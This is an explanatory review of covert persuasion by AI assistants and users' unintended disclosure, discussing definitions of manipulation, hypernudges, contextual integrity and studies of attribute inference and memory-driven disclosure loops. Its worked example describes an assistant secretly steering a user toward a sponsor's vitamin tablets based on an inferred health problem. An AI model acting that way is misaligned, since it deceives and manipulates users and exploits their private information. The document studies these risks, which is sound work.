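# Covert persuasion in generative AI outputs and users' unintended disclosure of preferences

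## What covert persuasion and unintended disclosure are

People who use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini tell them more than they intend to. A request for cheap dinner ideas can show that money is short, and a request to soften an email can show a quarrel at work. Unintended disclosure means revealing something about oneself through words or behaviour without meaning to. Assistants also influence their users, many of whom act on the advice they get. This influence is covert persuasion when the user cannot see its aim or method. What a user has unintentionally disclosed can help an assistant, or the company that runs it, choose the message most likely to persuade that user.

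In an invented case, a woman asks an assistant to draft a short, vague note to her employer about two days of sick leave. She mentions that this is her third absence since September and that mornings are the worst, but she names no illness. The assistant writes the note and records that she probably has a lasting problem with fatigue. Ten days later, she asks how to stay alert in long afternoon meetings. The assistant suggests daylight, a short walk and one brand of vitamin B12 tablets, and it writes more about the tablets than about the other two together. She buys a box of the tablets, whose maker pays the company behind the assistant.

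The process has four steps. Her remarks about absences and mornings are the signals. The assistant draws an inference from them, a conclusion about her that goes beyond what she stated. The inference and the sponsor's interest influence which message it chooses. Her purchase is the effect on the user.

Any of these steps can fail while the others hold. She might be up at night with a baby, which would make the inference wrong. The assistant might guess correctly but not use the guess. It might recommend the tablets to everybody, in which case the persuasion is covert but doesn't depend on her disclosure. Or she might have bought them anyway. Showing that a model can guess an illness from a note therefore doesn't prove that any product exploits the guess. Even a slanted answer doesn't prove that anyone's choice changed. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) point out in *Online Manipulation*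 that manipulation exists only where the attempt succeeds, and that success is often impossible to establish from outside. They therefore study "manipulative practices", strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation.

Much of this happens in parts of the system that the woman does not normally see. The sponsor's interest could reach the model through a system prompt, the instructions that the operator (the company offering the assistant) gives the model before the conversation. It could also come from training, the process that sets the model's parameters (its internal numerical values), which requires no written instruction. The assistant got the clue about her health from memory, a store of information from earlier conversations that it consults in later ones. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of memory feature from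 a model's memorisation of its training data. A user can view and delete entries in a memory store, but cannot do the same with facts absorbed into the parameters. If she had asked both questions in one conversation, the assistant would have had the clue without a memory feature.

Some disclosures are more deliberate than others. Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026), in *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States and found that they described what they needed rather than naming their disability. A wheelchair user who asks for ideas for an accessible date, for example, has revealed a disability without mentioning one. Most of these interviewees were experienced users who had thought about what they were revealing, whereas the woman with the sick note gave a similar clue without considering it. When deciding what to disclose, the interviewees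 considered two recipients, a patient listener that does not judge and a company that holds data. Whether they told an assistant more or less than they would tell a person depended on which recipient they had in mind. Twelve interviews cannot show how common either attitude is, but they do show why a user may speak freely to the patient listener and forget that the company is also receiving the information.

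### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, divide influence into coercion, exploitation and persuasion, and persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. They define a rationally persuasive output as one likely to shape, reinforce or change what users do, believe or prefer by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. A manipulative output is likely to have the same effect, but by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the user's decision-making. Deception, the instilling of false beliefs, is a special case of manipulation. They concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may give a client the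 scientific case for exercise and shame the client's body in the same session.

Susser and colleagues instead define manipulation as hidden influence. Persuasion openly offers reasons for the other person to assess. Coercion removes every acceptable option but one, and the coerced person knows it. Manipulation alters a decision without the target's awareness, or by undermining assumptions on which the target can usually rely. In one of their examples, friends parade fine martinis in front of someone who loves martinis but ought not to drink. They class this as temptation rather than manipulation, because the person feels the pull, knows where it comes from and can argue with it. In another, friends hear that the person plans an evening of drinking and share articles about the calories in alcohol where the person is likely to see them, without revealing why. The person decides not to drink,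 which is the better decision by their own standards. Susser and colleagues still call this manipulation, because the friends' reasons shaped the decision without the person's knowledge.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, rejects the idea that manipulation has to be hidden. A guilt trip, for example, can be blatant. He also doesn't think unnoticed influence is enough, since a patient may not pay attention to what an assisting nurse does during an operation, yet the nurse isn't manipulating the patient. Susser and colleagues argue that someone who knows they are being guilt-tripped either cannot resist the pressure, and is coerced, or can resist it and gives in to a bad reason. This keeps hiddenness in their definition of manipulation but departs somewhat from ordinary usage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) includes making someone feel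 guilty in its opening list of tactics, alongside charm and exaggeration.

Such cases are easier to describe with two terms, covert persuasion and manipulation. Covert persuasion is influence whose aim or method the person cannot see. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving them reasons they can assess. A guilt trip is manipulation even when it is done openly, and a concealed sponsorship is covert persuasion even if the product suits the buyer. A clear notice that the maker pays for mentions would reveal the assistant's aim, but the assistant would still be manipulating the woman if it played on her fear of losing her job to sell the tablets. Neither term requires a subliminal stimulus, one too brief or faint to perceive consciously, though some laws use these words differently.

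Definitions also differ on intent. Susser and colleagues reserve "manipulation" for cases where someone intends the influence to stay hidden. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) defines AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs. It leaves out intent because a system may persuade people of things its designers never had in mind. In one of its imagined examples, a user asks a virtual romantic partner what to have for dinner, and the reply names a restaurant that pays for "airtime". The motive there is clear, but a model could also come to favour a brand through an accident of training. The user would be no better able to see that bias than a paid one, so there is good reason to describe the influence before looking for who is responsible.

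### The objective, the technique and the data

Klenk observes that the aims or the means of an influence can be hidden. When an assistant builds up a picture of its user, the data it has about them can be hidden too.

The objective is what the answer is meant to achieve. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), a study of hidden incentives in everyday advice, contrasts a stated intent to help or inform with a hidden intent to sell an upgrade or keep the user coming back. The technique is how the answer influences the reader, through the order of the options, the space given to each, and the points left out. The data are the facts and guesses about the user that were used to shape the answer.

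Revealing one of these can leave the others hidden. If the tablets were labeled "sponsored", the woman would know that somebody pays, but not that the assistant showed them to her because of a remark about her mornings. An assistant could instead begin its answer with "since you've been so tired lately", which sounds considerate and reveals the data but not the sponsor. A user who knows about both the payment and the profile may still not notice that a cheaper product is missing from the list.

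It is unclear how much an operator would have to reveal before an influence stopped being hidden, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose objection Susser and colleagues discuss, doubts that the notion can be made precise. Governments put graphic health warnings on cigarette packets without explaining the psychology that makes them effective, yet few people would call the warnings covert. Susser and colleagues reply that people can rely on assumptions that usually hold. A smoker who sees the picture understands roughly who put it there and why. If the alcohol lobby turned out to have bribed officials to print the warnings so that smokers would drink instead, the same picture would have been a hidden influence, because her assumption would be false. This test also works well for AI assistants. A person who asks for advice ordinarily assumes that the assistant orders the options by how useful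 they are to that person, and a secret payment makes that assumption false.

### True answers that steer

Like the cigarette case, the sponsored answer can show that covert persuasion needs no false statement. Suppose every sentence about the tablets is correct: a lack of B12 can cause tiredness, the tablets contain B12, and shops sell them without a prescription. The answer still leaves out that extra B12 is unlikely to help somebody who already gets enough, and that a blood test would show whether she does.

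Susser and colleagues write that "the truth can also be used to control our decision-making." Their example is a campaign in which the state of Minnesota told residents that 90% of them pay their taxes, hoping to get the other 10% to pay. The figure was true, but they think the campaign was plausibly manipulative, depending on how the state presented it, because its purpose may have been hidden. El-Sayed and colleagues list several ways a model can do something similar. It can cherry-pick, leaving out relevant information so that attention goes to what remains. It can also use framing, for instance by giving a treatment's survival rate instead of its mortality rate, which is based on the same data but leaves a different impression.

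Every answer leaves things out, so omission alone does not make an answer covertly persuasive. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that any exchange has to structure its information somehow, even one that appeals to reason. Whether an answer is covert persuasion depends on why it took the shape it did, and in particular on whether it would have mentioned the blood test if nobody had paid. Reading a single answer closely seldom settles that, so one has to compare answers with and without the sponsor, and with and without the sick note.

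Another objection is that the tablets might do her good, but that would remove only one of the two kinds of harm that El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish. Outcome harms follow from what a person is led to do, while process harms come from influence that bypasses the person's judgement. They also do not consider tailoring, or fitting a message to a person, wrong in itself. Someone with a history of burnout has particular reasons to take a break from work, and giving that person those reasons is part of arguing well. They rank personalisation lowest among the mechanisms by risk of harm, and deception and lack of transparency highest. However, tailoring can make the harmful mechanisms more effective, since an anxious person is easier to frighten. On this view, the woman would have no grounds for complaint if the assistant had remembered her fatigue and told her about the blood test.

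### Hypernudges

A slanted answer persuades more strongly if the system adapts the next one to the user's reaction. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein define a "nudge" as any feature of how a choice is presented that predictably alters behaviour without forbidding options or significantly changing economic incentives, such as placing fruit in front of the chocolate cake. *'Hypernudge'* (Yeung, 2017) compares two nudges for drivers. A speed hump slows every vehicle, including ambulances. Google Maps suggests a route and, if the driver ignores it, works out another from the car's new position and live traffic. A hypernudge is a nudge that a system continually adjusts in this way to one person's data.

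Yeung describes feedback in three directions. A person's behaviour changes the options they see next. Data about that behaviour also goes to the designer, who can store it and use it for other purposes. Finally, the system uses trends across the whole population to refine what each individual sees, so it can act on patterns that the individual cannot notice.

Yeung had search engines and product recommendations in mind, but the description also closely fits a conversation. If the woman says she already takes vitamins, the next reply can drop the tablets and mention the same maker's sleep tea. El-Sayed and colleagues treat generative AI as a new kind of risk for related reasons: the system can adapt to what the user says in real time, long exchanges let it persuade in steps too small to notice, and people review very few of the conversations. One hypernudge can also reach millions of users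 at once, Yeung notes, whereas a speed hump affects a car or two at a time.

A hypernudge is not necessarily covert. Google Maps, for example, constantly adjusts its directions, but the driver chose the destination. Such adjustment becomes covert persuasion when it serves an aim or uses data that the person does not know about.

### Contextual integrity

Yeung's theory is about influence. For disclosure, the most useful idea is contextual integrity. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) ties privacy to the norms of particular settings. Information may flow freely as long as it follows the norms of the setting where the person gave it, so privacy doesn't require secrecy. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) specifies a flow by five parameters: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the transmission principle,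 which is the condition under which the information passes, such as consent or confidence. A patient's symptoms properly go to a doctor in confidence. Passing them to an advertiser breaks the norm and harms more than that patient, because people who fear such leaks may lie to their doctors or stay away.

The sick note fits most of this easily. The woman is both subject and sender, the information concerns her absences, and she shares it to get a letter. The recipient is harder to place, because the sponsor never learns anything about her and the company that later uses her remarks is the one that received them. On a strict reading, no information has flowed to a new party. Nissenbaum reports that a collaborator, Anupam Datta, has urged her to add use as a further parameter, and that she is increasingly persuaded. Advice based on inferred health is a strong argument for adding it.

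KC and colleagues describe a similar case. A cancer survivor has the right under national law not to declare the old diagnosis to an insurer. The survivor tells a chatbot about the fear that the cancer will return, and later asks the same chatbot for help with an insurance questionnaire. The chatbot's draft never mentions cancer, but it refers to regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break, and the insurer's software rates the applicant as a higher risk. KC and colleagues call such harm compositional: each step is lawful on its own, the harm would not occur if any step were missing, and the whole chain carries information out of the setting in which the person shared it. The example is hypothetical, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but it does explain why reviewing one step at a time can miss the problem. In the earlier example, drafting a note, remembering it,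 answering a question about meetings and having a sponsor may each look harmless.

Another difficulty is that the woman never disclosed the information at issue, only an absence count and a remark about mornings. Nissenbaum compares data to a food chain, in which higher-order facts are derived from lower-order ones, and asks whether the norms governing the lower-order facts are sufficient for what someone can infer from them. Her employer and the assistant that drafts the letter may properly know of three absences since September, but it does not follow that either may hold, or act on, the conclusion that she has a lasting problem with fatigue. How pressing this question is depends on how much a model can infer from so little information.

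## How a model infers preferences and feelings from ordinary messages

A model asked to write a sick note can plausibly guess the user's job and how she gets on with her manager. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, split such guesses into two steps. The model first extracts facts the user stated, such as a fever or a deadline. It then draws an inference by combining those facts with what it learned in training about workplaces, illnesses and groups of people.

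Monteiro and colleagues built a tool called the Reflective Layer to let people see the second step. It analyses a user's exported ChatGPT history. A small, cheap model turns each message into short factual records, each linked to its source message. The tool then finds related records from other conversations by matching words, favouring recent records, and passes the whole set to a stronger model. That model writes conclusions about the user in six categories: identity, psychological traits, interests, habits, relationships and goals. It gives each conclusion a confidence score and a sensitivity score. The sensitivity score depends on the type of information, the social setting, whether the user would expect the inference, and what harm could follow if others learned of it. A last pass merges duplicates, resolves contradictions and adjusts confidence scores as new records support or undercut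 the conclusions.

In one example, a user asks for help with a sick-leave note, says she can send a client handoff that night, and mentions waking up with a fever again. The tool infers that she may feel work pressure while sick, with a confidence of 78% and a sensitivity of 84%. It also infers, based largely on the word "again", that she may have an ongoing health problem. From 3,746 messages by 18 people, the tool drew 7,395 inferences, or about two per message, although it read at most four messages from any conversation.

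How many inferences a model makes depends partly on the developer's instructions. The extraction prompt in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) instructs the model to be exhaustive and encourages it to infer from implication alone. It reserves confidence scores between 0.1 and 0.29 for guesses that are "very speculative but plausible". These scores are the model's own estimates, not measured accuracy. Commercial assistants may work differently, and Monteiro and colleagues could not observe what ChatGPT infers about its users. An assistant may not need a written profile, since a model can take a user's fever into account when composing an answer without leaving a record of it.

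### How weak cues add up

The second step resembles Bayesian reasoning, in which each clue shifts the odds that something is true. The woman with the sick note gave two clues, a third absence since September and bad mornings. Suppose that 10% of employees have a lasting health problem. This is the prior probability, the estimate before any clue. Suppose also that a third absence is four times as common among them as among other employees, and that bad mornings are three times as common. These two numbers are likelihood ratios. The odds of a lasting problem start at 1 to 9, and each clue multiplies them:

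1/9 × 4 × 3 = 12/9

Odds of 12 to 9 are a probability of 12/21, or about 57%. The absences alone would have given odds of 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%.

The multiplication works only if the clues are independent given the trait. Among people with a lasting problem, those with three absences and those without must be equally likely to have bad mornings, and the same must be true among people without a lasting problem. Suppose 100 of 1,000 employees have a lasting problem. Of those 100, 40 have three absences, and 24 of the 40 also have bad mornings. Of the other 900, 90 have three absences, and 18 of the 90 also have bad mornings. So 24 of the 42 people who fit both clues have a lasting problem, which is the same 57%. But new parents miss work and sleep badly because of the baby. If such parents raise the number of people who fit both clues without having a lasting problem from 18 to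 45, only 24 of the 69 people who fit both clues have one, or about 35%.

A language model does not have to do this calculation explicitly to make the same mistakes, such as counting one cause twice or starting from a prior that does not fit the user's population. Even if the 57% is correct, an assistant that treated all of these women as ill would be wrong about 43 in every 100.

### How accurate the guesses are

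*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) reports the first comprehensive test of what general-purpose models can infer about a writer from a text. In one example, a commuter complains of always getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers use this manoeuvre. The main test used 520 Reddit profiles and eight attributes, including age, income and place of birth. GPT-4, the best of nine models, was right on its first guess 85.5% of the time and within three guesses 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex, at 97.8%, and worst on income, at 62.5%. Staab and colleagues estimated that using a model costs a hundredth as much as using human readers and takes 1/240 of the time.

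However, the researchers decided the "right answers" themselves after reading the profiles. They also picked forums where people were likely to give personal details, and scored only the attributes of which a human reader felt at least quite certain. The 85.5% therefore measures how often the model's answers matched those of careful readers, on questions those readers could answer. The success rate for a random Reddit user would probably be lower.

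Larger models in the same family generally infer more. Staab and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 51% for the Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters to 66% for the one with 70 billion. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports the same tendency within Llama 2 and Qwen3 but not across families, since a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model beat a larger Qwen3 model.

For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also stated their age, gender and country. The researchers removed messages in which users identified themselves, for example as a single mother or a 22-year-old student. They had Llama 3.3, a model that anyone can download and run, guess the users' age, gender and country from the remaining messages. They report F1 scores, which combine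 the share of the model's guesses that are right with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Attribute | Always guessing the commonest answer | Llama 3.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Country | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.51 |

The first 5% of a history contained most of the information that indicated country and gender. Llama 3.3 is much less capable than the best models of late 2026, which might infer more or refuse the task.

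Few users state their age or gender outright. A classifier found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages, but it labeled only 1.5% of those messages as revealing age and 0.3% as revealing gender. Jobs, education and daily habits made up over 40%. The 34.5% figure is probably too high, because the classifier was instructed to assume that whatever users asked about applied to them unless they clearly said otherwise.

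Much of what advertisers and campaigners want to know is harder to infer. For a subgroup of 212 Indian users, Llama 3.3 scored 0.78 on education but 0.56 on income and 0.52 on voting preference. Search histories gave better results than chats for income and religion, but worse results for voting. Personality is also hard to infer. According to *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), a system that Dai, Jayaratne and Jayatilleke developed on more than three million job-interview transcripts reached an average correlation of 0.37 with personality traits, which explains about 14% of the variation between people. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) compared three models' readings of 555 interviews with the speakers' own questionnaire answers, and it also stresses that such inference is still limited. Sellers may not need much accuracy, though,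 because guesses slightly better than chance can be worth acting on across millions of users if mistakes cost the seller almost nothing.

### Stereotyped guesses

Most of the errors in Zaman and Garimella's study involved particular groups. Llama 3.3 classified 165 of the 360 women as men. It placed roughly a quarter of the Nigerian users and half of the Pakistani users in the wrong country, often the United States or Britain. It correctly identified none of the 59 users aged 45 or over.

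Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the model's explanations for its guesses and found four recurring assumptions: that people with technical questions are men, that technically skilled people live in the West, that fluent English speakers are American, and that people with up-to-date interests are young. For instance, the model placed older users who discussed 3D modelling software in a younger age bracket. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer, but here the mistakes closely match the stated reasons.

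This error seems to come from a badly chosen prior. Americans may well have written much of the fluent technical English in a model's training text, but that is a poor basis for guessing about an engineer in Lagos. Brazilian users mostly escaped the error because they wrote in Portuguese. A wrong guess can still harm the engineer, who may get American prices and legal advice and cannot correct an assumption she never sees.

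### Mental health from a single conversation

Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found personal health data in 21% of 179,057 ChatGPT conversations from the same four countries. They also report that ChatGPT's memory tends to record passing symptoms as lasting diagnoses.

In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) simulated 240 conversations to measure how much a single one can reveal about mental health. They based the simulated people on profiles from a US national health survey, a third each with low, moderate and serious distress. One model played the person and another played the chatbot. The researchers instructed the first to write briefly, treat personal information as private and deflect anything that seemed too sensitive. An inference model then tried to infer 21 attributes,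 from age and occupation to counselling history, from the transcript alone.

The model found evidence for about nine attributes per conversation, and 76.5% of its first guesses were right, so it recovered about a third of the average profile. In the most extreme case, when allowed three guesses per attribute, it recovered 15 of the 21 attributes of a married 43-year-old hospital clinician with a child at home, an anxiety disorder and depression. Profiles with serious distress revealed no more than those with low distress.

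When the inference model offered a guess about a person's current or past mental health conditions, it was right 95% of the time. But it was right 51% of the time about how often the person felt depressed and 40% of the time about how often they got emotional support.

Wang and colleagues report that 239 of the 240 conversations exposed at least one sensitive mental health attribute, but this result is less impressive than it sounds. They count an attribute as exposed if any of three guesses is correct, and one attribute is a distress rating with only three levels, so three different guesses always include the right one. The first guess at this rating was right 65% of the time, compared with about a third by chance.

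The inference model found evidence for about nine attributes in both the simulated conversations and transcripts of real counselling sessions, but the attributes differed. It found signs of how depressed the person was in 86% of the simulated conversations and 27% of the real ones. For the person's sex, the figures were 25% and 86%. The simulated people's emotions also varied far less from one message to the next. The real transcripts had no profiles to check the inferences against, so the accuracy figures apply only to simulated people.

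### Voice, timing and the limits of emotion inference

A spoken conversation adds pitch, pace and the rhythm of turn-taking, but these extra signals do not guarantee a reliable reading. In *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026) had three models that accept both audio and text (GPT-4o audio and two versions of Gemini Flash) rate the same call-centre conversations repeatedly on 213 measures of the users' states. Only 31 measures met their criteria for reliability. If a model rates a recording as tense on the first run and calm on the second, an assistant cannot use the rating to decide how to speak to that caller. Some of the unstable measures became stable once the researchers aggregated the scores, which may help a company that studies its calls afterwards, but not an assistant that has to adapt during the call. Newer models may be more consistent.

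Consistent inferences are not necessarily accurate, because a model can make the same mistake every time. Krzemińska and colleagues cite a study in which language models averaged 81% on tests of emotional intelligence and people averaged 56%. But test questions supply the facts needed to find a correct answer, whereas a caller's flat tone could mean sadness, tiredness or a bad line. Krzemińska and colleagues also cite a review which found that many emotion-recognition systems rely on recordings of actors, and that this makes them look better than they would on spontaneous speech.

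Timing is just as ambiguous. A message sent at three in the morning might come from someone who cannot sleep or from a nurse on the night shift. An assistant could in principle also use typing speed, deletions and pauses before sending, but results from phone calls do not show how much these signals reveal about a person's mood.

### What users can foresee and hide

Users can hold back revealing details only if they know which details are revealing. In *Beyond PII* (personally identifiable information), Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested whether 240 adults in the United States could tell what a model could infer from a text. Each participant read four short texts, written in the style of online comments, and judged which of eight attributes a model could infer from each. Only one attribute was inferable from each text. Participants identified it 48% of the time, compared with 40% for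 random answers. They did best on location and relationship status, at over 60%, and worst on occupation, at 21%. Frequent chatbot users did no better than the others.

The researchers then revealed the inferred attribute and asked participants to rewrite the text so that a model could no longer infer it. Only 28% of their rewrites worked, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's. A tool for removing personal details did worse than the participants. In one text, the writer said that people had more respect for being driven around by them now that the writer had turned 30, and a model had inferred that the writer was a taxi driver. One participant changed the wording to "gave them rides", which left the clue in place, while ChatGPT removed the mention of driving.

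When participants rewrote text to hide an attribute, paraphrasing was the most common strategy and the least successful, at 37%. Making the text more ambiguous worked in 71% of cases, and replacing a specific term with a general one worked in 67%. Wang and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of successes and failures in their sample, so these rates show which strategies are better but overstate how often each succeeds. Participants also knew which attribute to hide, whereas someone writing to an assistant about a bad week at work would first have to realise that there was anything to hide.

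### How people react to inferences about themselves

Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what the Reflective Layer had inferred from their own histories, whereas participants in *Beyond PII* judged texts that were not about them. Nearly all of the 18 rated twelve inferences, six they had picked themselves and six the tool had picked for high sensitivity. Participants rated 77% of the 215 inferences as accurate. Their average comfort was 4 out of 5, and they reported far more interest than distress. One compared the experience to reading a journal.

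Even so, 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Some inferences were wrong. The tool treated a detail from a job description that one user had pasted in as a fact about them, and it inferred a personal interest in acting from another's brainstorming for a course. Other inferences were accurate but unwelcome. A participant who used ChatGPT mainly for work saw no reason for it to remember anything about family or emotions, and another felt that an inference about legal records and gender identity was something of a violation.

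Participants were less comfortable with intrusive inferences when those inferences also surprised them. Their comfort ratings averaged 1.7 for surprising intrusive inferences and 3.2 for expected ones. Since people are poor at predicting what a model can infer, many accurate inferences would presumably surprise users who saw them.

Participants' comfort also varied with the combination of who would use an inference and for what. Average comfort was 3.75 when the platform used it to improve later conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it to choose ads, and 2.34 when outside tools used it to act on the user's behalf. Each question paired one recipient with one use, so the effects of the two cannot be separated. The 18 participants were also mostly young, familiar with AI and willing to upload their chat histories, and other users may be less comfortable with all three uses.

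In the interviews, some participants feared that advertisers would exploit their health problems or other weak points. One worried less about ads, which are visible, than about an assistant quietly changing how it talks to people based on what it has inferred about them.

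## How memory and the assistant's replies lead users to reveal more

An assistant's inferences about a user can also change what the user says next. Suppose the assistant that drafted the woman's sick note later helps her plan a week of meetings and writes, "Since mornings are hard for you, I've put the long ones after lunch." She replies that this suits her, because her new medication leaves her drowsy until eleven. She has now confirmed the assistant's guess and told it about her medication, and it stores both, although it never asked about her health.

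*Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) describes a loop in which the assistant stores a cue about the user and assumes it is true in a later reply, the user affirms it or lets it pass, and the assistant stores the result. In one example, a user mentions changing shifts. In a later session, the assistant assumes the user works shifts, and the user agrees and adds a new detail.

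The assistant's remark about mornings contains a presupposition, something a sentence treats as already settled. The question "Are you ill?" would have prompted the woman to consider whether to answer, but the remark doesn't, because it is about the timetable and objecting would interrupt the planning. Kaneko and colleagues cite the philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker to support the claim that listeners ordinarily don't challenge a presupposition that is beside the point. Kaneko and colleagues also count assumptions that a reply never puts into words, as when a budget makes sense only for a family with children. They use "mention" for any reply that presupposes a fact about the user, states it outright or asks the user to confirm it.

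### Measuring the loop

Kaneko and colleagues tested the loop on 300 simulated users. Each had 24 attributes, including age, income, citizenship and disability, copied from one respondent to a US Census Bureau survey. Claude Sonnet 5 played the users, and each user made 80 requests to an assistant, one per session. The study tested four models as the assistant, two of them commercial (GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra) and two that anyone can download (DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B). After each session, the assistant's model added a summary to the user's record. In half of the runs, the assistant could read this record during later sessions. The requests were the same with and without access, so any difference between the records had to come from how the conversations went.

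Every five sessions, the assistant's model read the whole record and guessed all 24 attributes. Kaneko and colleagues call the weighted share of correct guesses leakage:

Leakage(s) = (1/N) Σₚ Σₐ wₐ · 1[ŷₚₐ(s) = yₚₐ]

Here N is the number of users, yₚₐ is the true value of attribute a for user p, and ŷₚₐ(s) is the model's guess after session s. The square bracket equals 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong guess or "undetermined". The weights wₐ add up to 1. An attribute gets less weight the more it overlaps statistically with the others, so that a model that infers both personal and household income does not get full credit twice.

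After 80 sessions, leakage averaged 59.3% with memory and 53.3% without. Fifteen of the 24 attributes have five or fewer possible values, so lucky guesses account for part of both figures. The gap generally widened over time, though early on the runs without memory sometimes leaked more, because users who had to explain themselves again wrote longer messages. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, recovered 66.3% from the same records, compared with 58.5%.

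The gap appeared mainly after the assistant began replying. Users revealed the value of an attribute in 21.2% of opening messages with memory and 20.5% without. In later turns, the rates were 18.5% with memory and 12.1% without. Of the replies written with memory, 38.1% carried forward a value that had come up only in an earlier session. In most of the extra disclosures, users stated outright something they had earlier only hinted at, as when the woman who had made a remark about mornings later made one about medication.

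Kaneko and colleagues also deleted the mentions from some memory-based replies, left the rest unchanged, and had the simulated user answer again. The share of next messages that revealed or narrowed down an attribute fell from 49.8% to 45.3%. It was 44.2% after replies written without memory, so the mentions accounted for most of the difference between replies with and without memory.

One mention also makes later mentions more likely. In sessions 41 through 50, the researchers removed every mention of a randomly chosen group of attributes. This prevented 21 first disclosures per 1,000 attributes, compared with the 9 or so expected if a mention affected only the user's next message.

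### Why correcting, refusing and ignoring do not help

Suppose the assistant had inferred that the woman was tired because she had a baby. She could correct it by saying that she lives alone, but that would reveal information about her household.

Refusing to discuss a subject can be as informative as discussing it. In one version of their experiment, Kaneko and colleagues had simulated users try not to state any attribute. When the assistant mentioned health insurance, uninsured users declined to discuss it in 21% of cases and insured users in 7%. After a refusal, the model's next guess leaned towards "uninsured". It was more accurate for uninsured users (about 41% correct, compared with 27% without a refusal) and less accurate for insured users (about 71%, compared with 90%). However, the researchers did not assign refusals at random, and the pattern depends on what Claude considers sensitive.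 When users were free to state their attributes, only 1% of their reactions were refusals.

The remaining option is to ignore the assumption, and users did so in about two thirds of cases. The researchers had instructed the summarising model to record only what the user said, but it sometimes recorded values that only the assistant had introduced, so wrong values could persist. Wrong values appeared in about 3% of replies, and users corrected 31% of them. Of those that users neither corrected nor refused to discuss, the model recorded 65% and repeated 46% in its next round of guesses.

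Kaneko and colleagues conclude that users cannot leave the loop on their own. This holds for anything a user can say in the conversation, but users of several commercial assistants can also open the memory and delete an entry, which the study's simulated users could not do.

### Changing the reply instead

Because the assistant's replies are part of the loop, Kaneko and colleagues tried changing them by instructing the assistant not to state, presuppose or ask the user to confirm any of the 24 attributes unless the user raised it in the current conversation. The assistant could still draw on what the user had asked for, tried or preferred before.

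They compared this with two user-side filters. The direct filter rejected any message that stated or confirmed an attribute, and the simulated user had to rewrite it. The strict filter also rejected messages that narrowed an attribute down. It could consult the user's true profile, which no real product could do. They also tried software that anonymised either the user's messages or the stored summaries. Another model rated the replies from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and for coherence with earlier conversations. The figures are averages for Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek V4-Flash.

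| Setting | Leakage | Helpfulness | Coherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No memory | 53% | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Memory | 58% | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Memory, instruction to the assistant | 53% | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Memory, direct filter | 53% | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| Memory, strict filter | 47% | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Memory, anonymised messages | 49% | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Memory, anonymised summaries | 51% | 4.0 | 3.5 |

The instruction removed the extra leakage and lowered coherence by 0.3 points. The strict filter removed more, but in effect gave users an assistant without memory. For a provider, the instruction is clearly the better choice, since it takes only one paragraph of text. However, it does not address the other 53%, which the model could infer from what users said anyway. When the assistant mentions less, users also lose one of the few signs of what it has concluded about them, a drawback the ratings do not capture.

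### Simulated users and real ones

Claude played the users in the experiment under an instruction never to contradict their attributes, so they could not lie about themselves. They also could not move house, lose a job, or take offence and leave. Kaneko and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with Mistral Small 4 as the user, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of Claude. But the two models may share habits that people lack, such as patiently answering whatever the assistant brings up.

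The researchers ran a pilot in which eight people each brought 30 requests from their own lives to an assistant. They switched its memory on and off in blocks of five sessions. Participants knew that memory access would vary but not when, and were asked not to state any of eight attributes. The model still guessed three to six of the eight correctly for each person. It made 31 of these correct guesses for the first time with memory on and 7 with memory off, and every participant had more with memory on. For seven participants, the model correctly guessed at least one attribute that they did not remember stating.

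With memory on, participants let 80% of mentions pass and affirmed 11%. Simulated users under comparable restrictions affirmed 2%, so the simulation may understate how readily people confirm a guess. With eight participants, the pilot can suggest the direction of the effect but not its size. It also can't show whether wrong guesses persist, because the researchers did not record participants' true attributes.

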